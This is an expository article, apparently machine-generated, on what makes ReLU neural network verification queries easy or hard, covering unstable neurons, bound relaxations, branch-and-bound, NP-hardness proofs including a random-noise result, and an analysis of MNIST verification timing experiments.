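# What makes a neural network verification query easy or hard in practice

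## What exact verification asks and what an unstable neuron is

Neural network verification is a field of computer science that seeks mathematical proofs about how trained neural networks behave. Unlike a test, which runs the network on one input, a proof covers every input in a region, usually infinitely many. Much of the interest in such proofs arose because accurate image classifiers often mislabel a photograph after its pixels have changed too little for a person to notice. Several defences against such changes looked sound when published, but new attacks later broke them. Verification is also applied to networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft on a possible collision course.

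A proof needs a precise statement. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so researchers verify narrower properties. The most studied is robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged.

### The query and its two possible answers

Each layer of a ReLU network applies an affine step, which multiplies the layer's inputs by fixed weights, sums them and adds a constant. Every layer but the last then passes each result z through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Layer i thus takes a vector a(i−1), computes z(i) = W(i)·a(i−1) + b(i), and outputs a(i) = max(0, z(i)). In a classifier, the last layer outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The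 number z that enters a ReLU is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron's phase is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise.

An instance, or query, consists of one network, one region of inputs and one property. For a robustness query the region is normally a box around a given input: every input whose coordinates each differ from the original by at most some number epsilon, the perturbation radius. The property concerns the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, write the query as a minimisation: find the smallest margin that any input in the region can produce. If that minimum is positive, the network is robust on the region. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample and the property is violated.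 (Papers differ on whether an exact tie counts as a violation.)

Many papers and tools report these two answers as UNSAT and SAT, terms from logic solvers that newcomers tend to read the wrong way round. The verifier receives a description of a counterexample, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no input fits it, so the property holds. The annual competition for verifiers, VNN-COMP, follows this convention. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) also make a time limit part of each instance.

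An exact, or complete, verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) contrasts exact verifiers with incomplete ones, which reason about an over-approximation of the network's possible outputs. An incomplete verifier leaves some robust inputs undecided however long it runs. An exact verifier can also time out and leave a query undecided, but a longer time limit may settle it.

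### Stable and unstable neurons

Without its ReLUs, a network would be a single affine function, which is easy to minimise over a box by setting each input coordinate to whichever end of its range lowers the result. A ReLU complicates this only if its neuron is unstable, meaning that it is active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others. The network then follows different affine functions in different parts of the box. All other neurons are stable. If a stable neuron's pre-activation is positive throughout the box, the ReLU does nothing and the verifier can delete it. If the pre-activation is negative throughout, the verifier can replace the neuron with a constant zero.

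Whether a neuron is stable therefore depends on the input region. The same neuron can be stable around one image and unstable around another, or stable at a small radius and unstable at a larger one.

Verifiers rarely know which neurons are truly unstable. To find the exact range of a neuron deep in the network, a verifier would have to minimise and maximise the neuron's pre-activation over the input region, which is the same kind of problem as the original query. Instead, it uses a faster method to compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the pre-activation, and treats the neuron as unstable if l < 0 < u. A neuron with l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0 is certainly stable, but a neuron with l < 0 < u may also be stable if its bounds are too loose to prove it.

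The number of "unstable neurons" a paper reports thus depends on the bounding method, and the difference can be large. On small classifiers for MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset, Xiao and colleagues found that plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs in the third layer by 128.5%. A tighter version of the same arithmetic kept the excess below 36.8% in that layer and below 0.4% in the first two. Tighter bounds take longer to compute, so the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues starts with interval arithmetic and uses linear programming, which is slower but tighter, only for neurons whose phase the intervals don't determine.

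### A network with three neurons

A network small enough to check by hand shows how these pieces fit together. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and the original input is (0.5, 0.5). Three hidden neurons compute z1 = x1 + x2 − 0.5, z2 = x1 − x2 and z3 = x1 − 2·x2 − 0.1. The margin is

margin = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) − ReLU(z3).

Interval bound propagation, the least computationally demanding way to bound neurons, starts with a range for each input coordinate and passes the ranges through the network layer by layer. For an affine step over a box, the bounds are the value at the centre plus or minus epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. So z1 lies within 0.5 ± 2·epsilon, z2 within 0 ± 2·epsilon and z3 within −0.6 ± 3·epsilon.

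| Neuron | Range at radius 0.15 | Phase | Range at radius 0.3 | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | stable, active | −0.1 to 1.1 | unstable |
| z2 | −0.3 to 0.3 | unstable | −0.6 to 0.6 | unstable |
| z3 | −1.05 to −0.15 | stable, inactive | −1.5 to 0.3 | unstable |

These ranges are exact in the first layer because the inputs vary independently, so the neurons computed to be unstable there are the ones that truly are. At radius 0.3 the property is violated, because the input (0.8, 0.2) has margin 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.4.

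At radius 0.15 the query takes more work. The smallest value of ReLU(z1) is 0.2, the largest value of ReLU(z2) is 0.3, and ReLU(z3) is zero, so intervals give a lower bound on the margin of 0.2 − 0.3 − 0 = −0.1. A negative lower bound does not settle the query, because there may be no input whose margin is that low. Here there is none, since z1 is 0.2 only at (0.35, 0.35) and z2 is 0.3 only at (0.65, 0.35), where z1 is 0.5. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately and then combines worst cases from different inputs.

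Loose bounds like these can also make a stable neuron look unstable. If the margin were the pre-activation of a neuron in a second hidden layer, a verifier that used only intervals would bound it between −0.1 and 0.8 and count the neuron as unstable. Its true range is 0.2 to 0.8, so the neuron is stable and active.

### Relaxing the unstable neuron

Verifiers can get tighter bounds than interval arithmetic gives by tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs. This is harder for an unstable neuron, because ReLU is not affine over its input range. A relaxation replaces the graph of the ReLU with a convex set that contains it and is easy to optimise over. If the property holds for everything the relaxation allows, it holds for the network.

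Tjeng and colleagues show where the usual relaxation comes from. They describe an unstable ReLU y = max(0, z), with bounds l and u, exactly by four inequalities and a switch s that must equal 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

With s = 0 the inequalities force y = 0, and with s = 1 they force y = z. If the switch may instead take any value between 0 and 1, what remains is a triangle in the plane of z and y. Two of its sides are the two arms of the ReLU itself. The third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which gives

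y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Its error is largest at z = 0, where the top edge is at −l·u/(u − l) and the true output is zero. Tighter bounds on the pre-activation shrink the triangle, and if either bound reaches zero, it collapses to a line segment.

For z2 at radius 0.15, with l = −0.3 and u = 0.3, the top edge is y ≤ 0.5·z2 + 0.15. The other two neurons are stable and need no relaxation. Substituting the edge for ReLU(z2) gives

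margin ≥ (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.15 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.65,

and the right-hand side is smallest at (0.35, 0.35), where it equals 0.05. That is positive, so the network is robust at this radius, and the verifier has proved it without considering the two phases of z2 separately. The true minimum is 0.2. The missing 0.15 is exactly the triangle's error at z2 = 0. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons such errors can accumulate from layer to layer until the bound falls below zero even though the property holds.

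### Splitting the query

When a bound is too weak, an exact verifier divides the query into smaller ones. On the small network one split on z2 is enough to find the exact minimum. In the branch where z2 ≤ 0, ReLU(z2) is zero and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.2 on the box. In the branch where z2 ≥ 0, ReLU(z2) equals x1 − x2, and the margin becomes

(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2 − 0.5,

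which is again at least 0.2. Both branches have a positive bound and together they cover the box, so the proof is complete.

The substitution in the second branch matters because a split helps only if the bounding method can use the constraint it adds. A verifier that split on z2 but kept bounding each neuron by intervals would still get 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 in that branch.

Verifiers can also split the input region, and even with two inputs the choice of split changes the amount of work. Cutting the range of x1 at 0.5 gives two smaller boxes. In the left one, z1 is at least 0.2 and z2 is at most 0.15, and in the right one, z1 is at least 0.35 and z2 is at most 0.3. Plain interval bounds then prove a margin of at least 0.05 in each half, although z2 is still unstable in both. Cutting the range of x2 at 0.5 works less well because the lower half keeps the bound of −0.1 and needs another cut.

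Branch-and-bound repeats this procedure. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems and computes a lower bound on the margin for each one. It closes those whose bound is positive, splits the rest, and starts again. If it finds an input with a negative margin, it stops and reports a violation, and if the list empties, the property is proved. Most verifiers also run a quick search for counterexamples before they branch.

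The best kind of split for a query depends largely on the size of the network. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks. An aircraft-advisory network with five inputs has few dimensions to split, but a small colour image has 3,072, and halving each one just once would produce 2^3072 boxes.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits but take longer to compute. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) notes that loose bounds on hidden neurons lead to deeper branching, yet existing verifiers usually compute those bounds only once, at the start. Recomputing them all can take 10 seconds per subproblem for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. *Clip-and-Verify* instead reuses constraints from earlier bounds and splits to shrink the input box and tighten the hidden bounds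 with far less computation. On one benchmark from the control of dynamical systems, this cut the number of subproblems from about 142 million to 5.3 million, but total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each remaining subproblem took longer.

### At most 2^U cases

Neuron splitting always terminates. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed phase, the network is a single affine function on the part of the box where those phases occur, and a linear program finds its exact minimum there. Each unstable neuron has two phases, so U unstable neurons give at most 2^U cases. The small network has two cases at radius 0.15 and at most eight at radius 0.3, though some of the eight don't occur for any input.

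Only the unstable neurons count toward the exponent. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it. But even 100 such neurons give 2^100 cases, or about 10^30, far more than any computer could check one by one. The general problem is NP-hard, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on some instances.

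Real queries often fall far below this bound. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 186 queries on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs, so the bound can be as high as 2^300, or about 10^90. When researchers first posed these queries in 2017, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them. Zhou and colleagues report that an earlier configuration of the same verifier proved 138 of the properties with about 7.2 million subproblems in total.

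Some queries need no branching. In 2017 Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on an MNIST classifier that its designers had trained to be easy to certify, and the median number of search nodes per query was zero. The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program that searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds, and never splits. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,007 by counterexample and 544 by proof, though it also gave 14 incorrect answers. α,β-CROWN, by comparison, solved 3,164. Participants voted on which benchmarks entered that track, so these shares are weak evidence about verification queries in general, but they show how much a single round of bounding can settle.

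Even the best available tools fail to settle some other queries. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who contributed a benchmark to the same competition, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries, 10,000 for each of six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 timed out. The share of timeouts ranged from 1.32% to 14.33% across the networks. On each network, the verifier settled the queries for some images within 10 seconds but could not settle others in 1,000. Network size cannot explain this variation within each network, because the architecture, weights and perturbation radius stayed the same and only the image changed.

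## Why verification is NP-hard, and whether random noise removes the hardness

Splitting on U unstable neurons can take 2^U cases, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any other algorithm avoids exponential growth on every network. The argument is based on a comparison with 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known fast algorithm.

### What NP-hardness means

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or". A literal is a true/false variable or its negation, so one clause might be "A or not B or C". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. 3-SAT is in the class NP because every "yes" answer has a short certificate, here the assignment itself, that a program can check in polynomial time. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time never exceeds some fixed power of the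 input's length.) A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable certificates can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for 3-SAT, and therefore for every problem in NP. The usual proof is a reduction, a polynomial-time procedure that turns any 3-SAT formula into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. For verification, the reduction must produce a network, an input box and a property such that a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. An exact verifier that ran in polynomial time on all queries would then solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

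NP-hardness describes a family of queries whose size grows without limit. It doesn't give the running time of any single query, such as one of the 186 on the ACAS Xu networks, or show how common hard queries are. The networks in a reduction are built by hand to encode a formula, and training on images or flight data may never produce anything like them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) published their NP-completeness proof in *Reluplex* alongside a new verifier. They expected poor performance in the worst case but wrote that performance in practice "can be quite reasonable", as it often is for logic solvers.

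A counterexample is a short certificate that a property is violated, but no known kind of short certificate exists for every robust network. Papers therefore describe the same difficulty as NP-hardness when the question is whether a counterexample exists, and as coNP-hardness when the question is whether the property holds.

### From the first proof to very small networks

The reduction by Katz and colleagues gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network computes a negation as 1 − x. For a clause with literal values q1, q2 and q3 it computes

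1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if at least one literal is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The network then adds up the clauses, and the query asks whether the sum can equal the number of clauses.

This works as long as every input is exactly 0 or 1. But the input region is a box, which also contains all the fractions in between. If every input is 1/2, then every literal is 1/2, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5, and the network counts every clause as satisfied, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by adding, for each input x and a very small number ε, the expression

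ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

and requiring its value to lie between 0 and ε. They believed that this forced x to within ε of 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement. At x = 2ε, for example, the expression is 0, which is allowed. The input with 1/2 everywhere also passes, so every formula would have counted as satisfiable under the reduction. Sälzer and Lange replaced the expression with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and required it to be zero. Katz and colleagues repaired the same step differently in an extended version of their paper.

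A second gap was in the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, but a certificate has to be short, and they gave no limit on how many digits a counterexample might need. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. Once every phase is fixed, only a linear program remains, as at the end of neuron splitting, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Verification therefore takes polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Sälzer and Lange saw neither gap as a reason to doubt that the problem is NP-complete.

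An expanded paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), goes beyond the repaired proof and shows that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The network used in the proof has 2n + m ReLUs for a formula with n variables and m clauses. The problem stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, which answers the objection that hand-built networks use unusual weights.

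Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, removed the dependence on the input region. They described the case of one hidden layer and one output as open, although Sälzer and Lange had already proved a version of it for inputs between 0 and 1. The newer proof covers any fixed region that contains a small ball. It starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights w, and uses the network

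output = sum over edges (i, j) of w(i, j) · |x_i − x_j|,

which needs two ReLUs per edge. If x is 1 on some of the graph's nodes and 0 on the rest, the output is the total weight of the edges between the two groups. Deciding whether any division of the nodes gives a positive total is NP-complete, and Froese and colleagues show that the output can be positive only if such a division exists. Scaling x down scales the output down but does not change its sign, so if there is a counterexample at all, there is one arbitrarily close to the origin. A shift of the biases moves the origin to any chosen point of the region. A small perturbation radius is therefore no protection in the worst case, because for every radius, however small, there are networks that are hard to verify within it.

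*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proved that verification is NP-complete even for deep networks with only four inputs and at most four neurons in each hidden layer. Four inputs are too few to give each variable its own, so the proof stores a long string of bits in the base-4 digits of a single number, using only the digits 1 and 3. Most points of a box are not valid codes, which is another form of the fractional-input problem. Because a ReLU network is continuous, it can't map every point of the box to a valid code unless it maps them all to the same one. The network in the proof detects invalid codes instead. It processes the digits one at a time, and one of its four coordinates becomes positive at the first invalid digit and stays positive, so the property can exclude these inputs.

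The same construction covers a network that runs repeatedly on its own output, as in a control loop. If the number of repetitions has no limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the state ever enters a given region. Bournez and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, the computation needed for verification grows with depth or with the number of steps, and that making a network narrower does not make verification tractable.

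### Four ReLUs per clause

All these proofs use weights that fit together exactly, which training does not produce. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that adding random noise to the weights does not, in general, remove the hardness. The proof relies on a network that still encodes a formula after noise has changed every weight. The gap between theory and practice therefore cannot be explained in general by assuming that hard instances disappear when the weights change slightly.

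The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The value of a literal is x if the variable appears plainly and 1 − x if it appears negated. Each clause gets four ReLUs. Three of them, one for each literal, compute ReLU(literal − 1/2), and the output layer multiplies each by 2/3. A true literal thus adds 1/3 and a false one adds nothing. The fourth computes

ReLU((sum of the three literals)/3 − 1/3),

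and the output layer subtracts it. Its purpose is to cancel the surplus when more than one literal is true. With k true literals the clause contributes k/3 − (k − 1)/3 = 1/3 if k is at least 1, and nothing if k is 0.

| True literals | Added by the three literal ReLUs | Subtracted by the fourth | Contribution of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
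| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

At any true/false assignment the output is therefore one third of the number of satisfied clauses. If the formula has m clauses, the largest output over all assignments is

(m − fewest unsatisfied clauses)/3.

It remains to show that no fractional input gives a larger output, the point on which the 2017 proof failed. For one clause, let s be the sum of its three literal values, and let D be the sum of the distances from those values to the nearest whole number, 0 or 1. Adding up the four ReLUs and simplifying gives

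contribution = (min(s, 1) − D)/3.

Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 (with 1/2 rounding up) never lowers any clause's contribution. If rounding makes the clause true, its contribution becomes 1/3, which is the most the formula allows for any input, because min(s, 1) is at most 1 and D is never negative. If rounding makes the clause false, all three literals have rounded down to 0. Each literal's value was then equal to its distance from the nearest whole number, so s = D, and the contribution before rounding was (min(D, 1) − D)/3, which is at most zero. After rounding it is exactly zero. Some true/false assignment therefore attains the maximum over the whole box. The input with 1/2 everywhere, which satisfied every clause in the 2017 construction, now gives −1/6 per clause.

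Soltanalian also checked the formula numerically on 18 random formulas with up to 47 clauses, and the results from an independent optimiser matched it to within rounding error. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) builds a different network, with two hidden layers, in which rounding also never lowers the output.

The clause network also shows that a relaxation can give no information about the answer. If a clause has three different variables, all four of its ReLUs are unstable over the box. The pre-activation of a literal ReLU ranges from −1/2 to 1/2, so the top edge of its triangle relaxation is at half the literal's value. At the input with 1/2 everywhere, the relaxation therefore allows the three literal ReLUs to add 1/2 per clause, and the fourth subtracts 1/6, leaving 1/3. The resulting upper bound on the output is m/3 for every formula, satisfiable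 or not. A verifier has to branch to improve this bound. Splitting on a literal ReLU fixes whether its variable is above or below 1/2, so branch-and-bound on this network becomes a search through truth assignments.

### Adding noise to every weight

In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses any instance of a problem, random noise slightly changes each number in it, and the analyst averages the algorithm's running time over the noise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced the method to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though it takes exponentially many steps on some inputs. If the average is polynomial for every instance the adversary could choose, then small random changes usually make hard instances easy, and a user whose data contain some randomness will almost never encounter a hard one.

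In Soltanalian's version, each weight and bias of the network receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, while the input box and the threshold in the property stay fixed. The noisy parameters are then rounded to a fine grid, so that an exact verifier receives numbers with finitely many digits, and clipped to lie between −2 and 2.

Noise would break a naive version of the reduction. A satisfiable formula with m clauses gives a maximum output of m/3, and one whose best assignment leaves one clause unsatisfied gives (m − 1)/3. This gap stays at 1/3 however long the formula is, but the combined noise in the network's parameters, of which there are up to 14m + 4, can shift the output by an amount that grows with m. In a large network, the shift could easily exceed 1/3.

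Soltanalian avoids this by starting from a stronger theorem, which Johan Håstad published in 2001. Suppose a formula is known to be either satisfiable or one in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied. Deciding which is still NP-hard. The maximum output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. With the threshold halfway between, at 19m/60, the maximum is always at least m/60 away from it, a distance that grows with the number of clauses.

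The noise has to cover that distance to change the answer. A change in an input weight or bias of a hidden ReLU can shift the output by at most twice as much, because inputs are at most 1, a ReLU never enlarges a difference, and clipping keeps output weights at 2 or below. Output weights and the output bias have smaller effects. Summed over all parameters, these multipliers come to at most 23m. The average size of a standard Gaussian variable is about 0.8, so at σ = 2^−11, or about 0.0005, the average total shift is at most

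23m × 0.8/2048 ≈ 0.009m.

The distance to the threshold is m/60, or about 0.017m, so the total shift would have to be almost twice the upper limit on its average to change the answer. That is very unlikely, because the total is a sum of thousands of independent terms when m is large, and its random variation grows only with the square root of m. Soltanalian bounds the probability of a changed answer by e^(−m/8), with a generous allowance for rounding. Copying the formula 64 times with fresh variables ensures that m is at least 64, so the answer stays the same with probability greater than 0.9996.

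Small simulations illustrate why the distance to the threshold must grow with the network. Soltanalian joined up to 128 copies of an eight-clause network and measured the noise level at which the guarantee held in half the trials. When every copy contained an unsatisfiable clause, so that the distance grew with the number of copies, this level stayed near 0.0011. When only one copy contained one, the level fell from 0.00115 for a single copy to 0.0000085 for 128. The first kind of network actually tolerated much more noise than the guarantee allowed. At a noise level of 0.042, the answer stayed correct in about 70% of trials with one copy and 99% with 128. At 0.063, the noise systematically shifted the maximum in one direction, and adding copies no longer brought the rate of correct answers to 100%.

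Suppose that some exact verifier had a polynomial average running time under this noise, whichever network the adversary chose. Anyone could then decide Håstad's formulas by building the clause network, adding the noise, and stopping the verifier if it exceeds 100 times its average running time. This procedure can go wrong if the noise changes the answer, if the verifier runs out of time (a probability of at most 1/100), or because a computer can only approximate Gaussian noise (at most another 1/100). BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3, and the total here is far below that. Such a verifier would therefore place every problem in NP in BPP, so none can exist if NP is not contained in BPP, a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

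Under that assumption, no exact verifier has a polynomial average running time on every network after noise is added. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per hidden ReLU, and weights between −1 and 1 before the noise. Proving it at one noise level is enough, because a smoothed guarantee would have to hold at every level.

The hardness of noisy worst cases also applies to approximation. The clause formula implies that a polynomial-time method could separate Håstad's two kinds of formula if it always computed an upper bound on the output less than a ninth above the true maximum. So unless P = NP, every polynomial-time relaxation overestimates the maximum by at least a ninth on some of these networks, before any noise is added. Froese and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Weng and others (2018) that approximation is hard for networks of unlimited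 depth.

### What the noise theorem leaves open

In Soltanalian's theorem, an adversary still chooses the network, and only the noise is random. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The theorem also allows polynomial-time algorithms for restricted classes, such as networks with a limited number of unstable neurons or a fixed number of inputs, and for margins that training might produce. In the clause network, nearly every ReLU is unstable, with bounds far from zero on both sides, and noise of 0.0005 does not change that. The theorem therefore rules out a little randomness in the weights as a general explanation of why verification is often easy, but the number of unstable neurons could still explain it.

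The work is a single-author technical report. The author thanks Vincent Froese for feedback and discloses substantial use of large language models to explore and check the proof and to draft the text. Readers can check the clause formula and the comparison between noise and distance by hand, as above. The remaining steps, on sampling the noise and converting average running time into a time limit, use standard techniques.

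In September 2026 Wurm discussed the theorem, without re-deriving its proof, alongside a related result of his own. He lets each parameter vary within a small range and asks whether any combination of parameters and input leads to a violation. Because this problem multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs, it is hard even for networks without ReLUs, whose ordinary verification takes polynomial time. Its complexity class, the existential theory of the reals, contains NP and is probably larger. Random changes to the weights therefore do not make verification easy in general, and allowing for every possible small change makes it harder.

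A theory of typical hardness would bound a verifier's running time on a random draw from a probability distribution over trained networks and the inputs and radii that people query. This distribution is hard to write down because it depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm. Networks with random, untrained weights are easier to analyse. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a probabilistic guarantee on how far an input to such a network is from the nearest input with a different classification. In experiments, networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, mostly followed the same pattern. The paper conjectures that the guarantee extends to trained networks if their training labels look typical of what a randomly initialised network would produce.

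That guarantee concerns whether a query is robust or violated at a given radius, not how long a verifier needs to find out. A proof of robustness can be hard to find even when the query is far from any violation. In Soltanalian's networks, the output of a robust instance stays at least m/60 below the threshold everywhere in the box, but no polynomial-time verifier can tell all such instances from the violated ones unless P = NP.

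## The MNIST experiment that linked running time to unstable neurons

The idea that unstable neurons matter more than network size comes largely from an experiment by Tjeng and colleagues, first circulated in 2017 and published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019. Earlier exact verifiers had handled MNIST classifiers with at most 200 neurons. The new verifier settled every image in the MNIST test set on a classifier with 4,804 neurons, usually within seconds. Tjeng and colleagues gave two reasons: most ReLUs are provably stable once the input is confined to a small box, and bounds on the scores often rule out most of the wrong answers in advance.

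### Five networks at radius 0.1

The verifier turns each query into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables include the 0-or-1 switches described earlier, one for each ReLU that the verifier cannot prove stable. The commercial solver Gurobi then runs branch-and-bound on the switches, solving one linear program at each node of the search tree.

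Each query checked whether changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could make the network misread a digit. The solver had a limit of 1,200 seconds per query on a machine with eight virtual processors. The experiment used five networks, all trained to resist such changes. Two used adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images found by an attack. The other three used certified training, which minimises a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss.

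| Network | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Labels ruled out | Timeouts | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | none | 3.52 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 3.00% | 135.74 s |
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 0.01% | 46.33 s |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | none | 3.69 s |
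| One layer of 500, certified | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 16.45% | 312.43 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but queries on the adversarially trained one took 39 times as long on average, and it had 4.5 times as many possibly unstable neurons. Total size does not determine running time. The large convolutional network has ten times as many ReLUs as either small one, but less than 1% of them were possibly unstable, and its queries took a third as long as those on the adversarially trained small network.

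The measured time was 39 times lower for the small network with fewer unstable neurons, a tiny difference compared with what the worst case allows. As Zhou and colleagues point out, stabilising k neurons divides the worst-case number of subproblems by 2^k. Going from 546 unstable neurons to 121 would therefore divide it by 2^425, or about 10^128. The number of unstable neurons, U, may help to rank networks by running time, but the formula 2^U gives almost no information about how long they take to verify.

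The number of possibly unstable neurons also doesn't always rank the networks correctly by running time. The network with a single layer of 500 ReLUs had slightly fewer than the large convolutional network, 298 against 312, but took nearly seven times as long. Among six further networks in the paper's appendix, a residual network (one with connections that skip layers) for CIFAR-10 had 1,906 possibly unstable neurons out of 107,496 ReLUs, but its mean time was only 15.23 seconds. That average may make the network seem easier to verify than it is, because it misclassified 73% of the test images even without any perturbation, and a verifier can settle such a query by checking the original image.

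Tjeng and colleagues claimed only that time was "more strongly correlated" with the number of unstable ReLUs than with the total number. Their published averages support this. Across all eleven networks, the rank correlation between mean time and unstable count is about 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, compared with about 0.25 for total ReLUs. But eleven networks is a small sample, seven of them use one of two architectures and the same training method, and none had ordinary training. The paper also reports averages for each network rather than the count and time for each query, so readers can't tell from it whether the count separates easy images from hard ones on the same network.

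### Labels ruled out in advance

A digit classifier has ten scores, and a counterexample needs only one wrong score to exceed the correct one. The verifier encodes this as a maximum over the scores, with another 0-or-1 variable for each label that might have the highest score. Suppose the bounds place the score for "3" between 4 and 9 and the score for "7" between −2 and 3. The score for "7" can't be the highest, so the verifier drops that label and its variable. The solver must then rule out a counterexample for each wrong label that remains.

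Among the first five networks, mean time tended to be lower where the verifier had ruled out more labels. This could explain why the 500-ReLU network took so long, since the verifier ruled out almost no labels for it. But the large convolutional network had the most labels ruled out and still took 46 seconds, while the 400-ReLU network had fewer ruled out and took under four seconds. Across all eleven networks, the relation nearly disappears, with a rank correlation of about −0.15.

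The size of the search may be more closely related to label elimination than total time is. The appendix lists four versions of the small convolutional network. Each was trained with the same certified method for a different radius, then verified at that radius.

| Radius | Possibly unstable | Labels ruled out | Mean search nodes | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 6.57 | 1.91 | 3.52 s |
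| 0.2 | 116 | 5.84 | 15.71 | 7.32 s |
| 0.3 | 151 | 4.57 | 31.58 | 5.13 s |
| 0.4 | 173 | 2.67 | 57.32 | 5.07 s |

From the first row to the last, the mean number of nodes grew thirtyfold, although the number of unstable neurons rose by less than half. The verifier also ruled out fewer and fewer labels. The share of images with a counterexample (including those already misclassified) rose from 4% to 49%, so the four networks differ in more than the number of unstable neurons and the number of labels ruled out. Those two numbers are also related, because loose bounds in the early layers carry through to the later ones, where they leave more neurons unstable and make the ranges of the final scores overlap.

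### Timeouts and slow searches

A query that times out counts as about 1,200 seconds in the average, however long it would have taken to finish. Timeouts therefore account for roughly 197 of the 312 seconds on the 500-ReLU network and 36 of the 136 seconds on the adversarially trained convolutional network. The queries that finished took about 138 seconds on average on the first network and 103 on the second, so the order of the five networks stays the same without the timeouts.

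The sizes of the gaps are less certain. With a limit of 12,000 seconds, the mean for the 500-ReLU network could have been anywhere from just over 312 seconds to about 2,090, depending on how long the unfinished queries took. Timeouts also make the 39-fold difference between the two small convolutional networks a lower bound, because only the slower network had them.

The queries also varied widely in difficulty, which the averages don't show. On the adversarially trained convolutional network, at least half of the queries needed no branching, despite the 546 possibly unstable neurons. Nine in ten needed at most 201 nodes, but the hardest 1% needed 20,000 or more, so a small minority of images accounted for most of the search.

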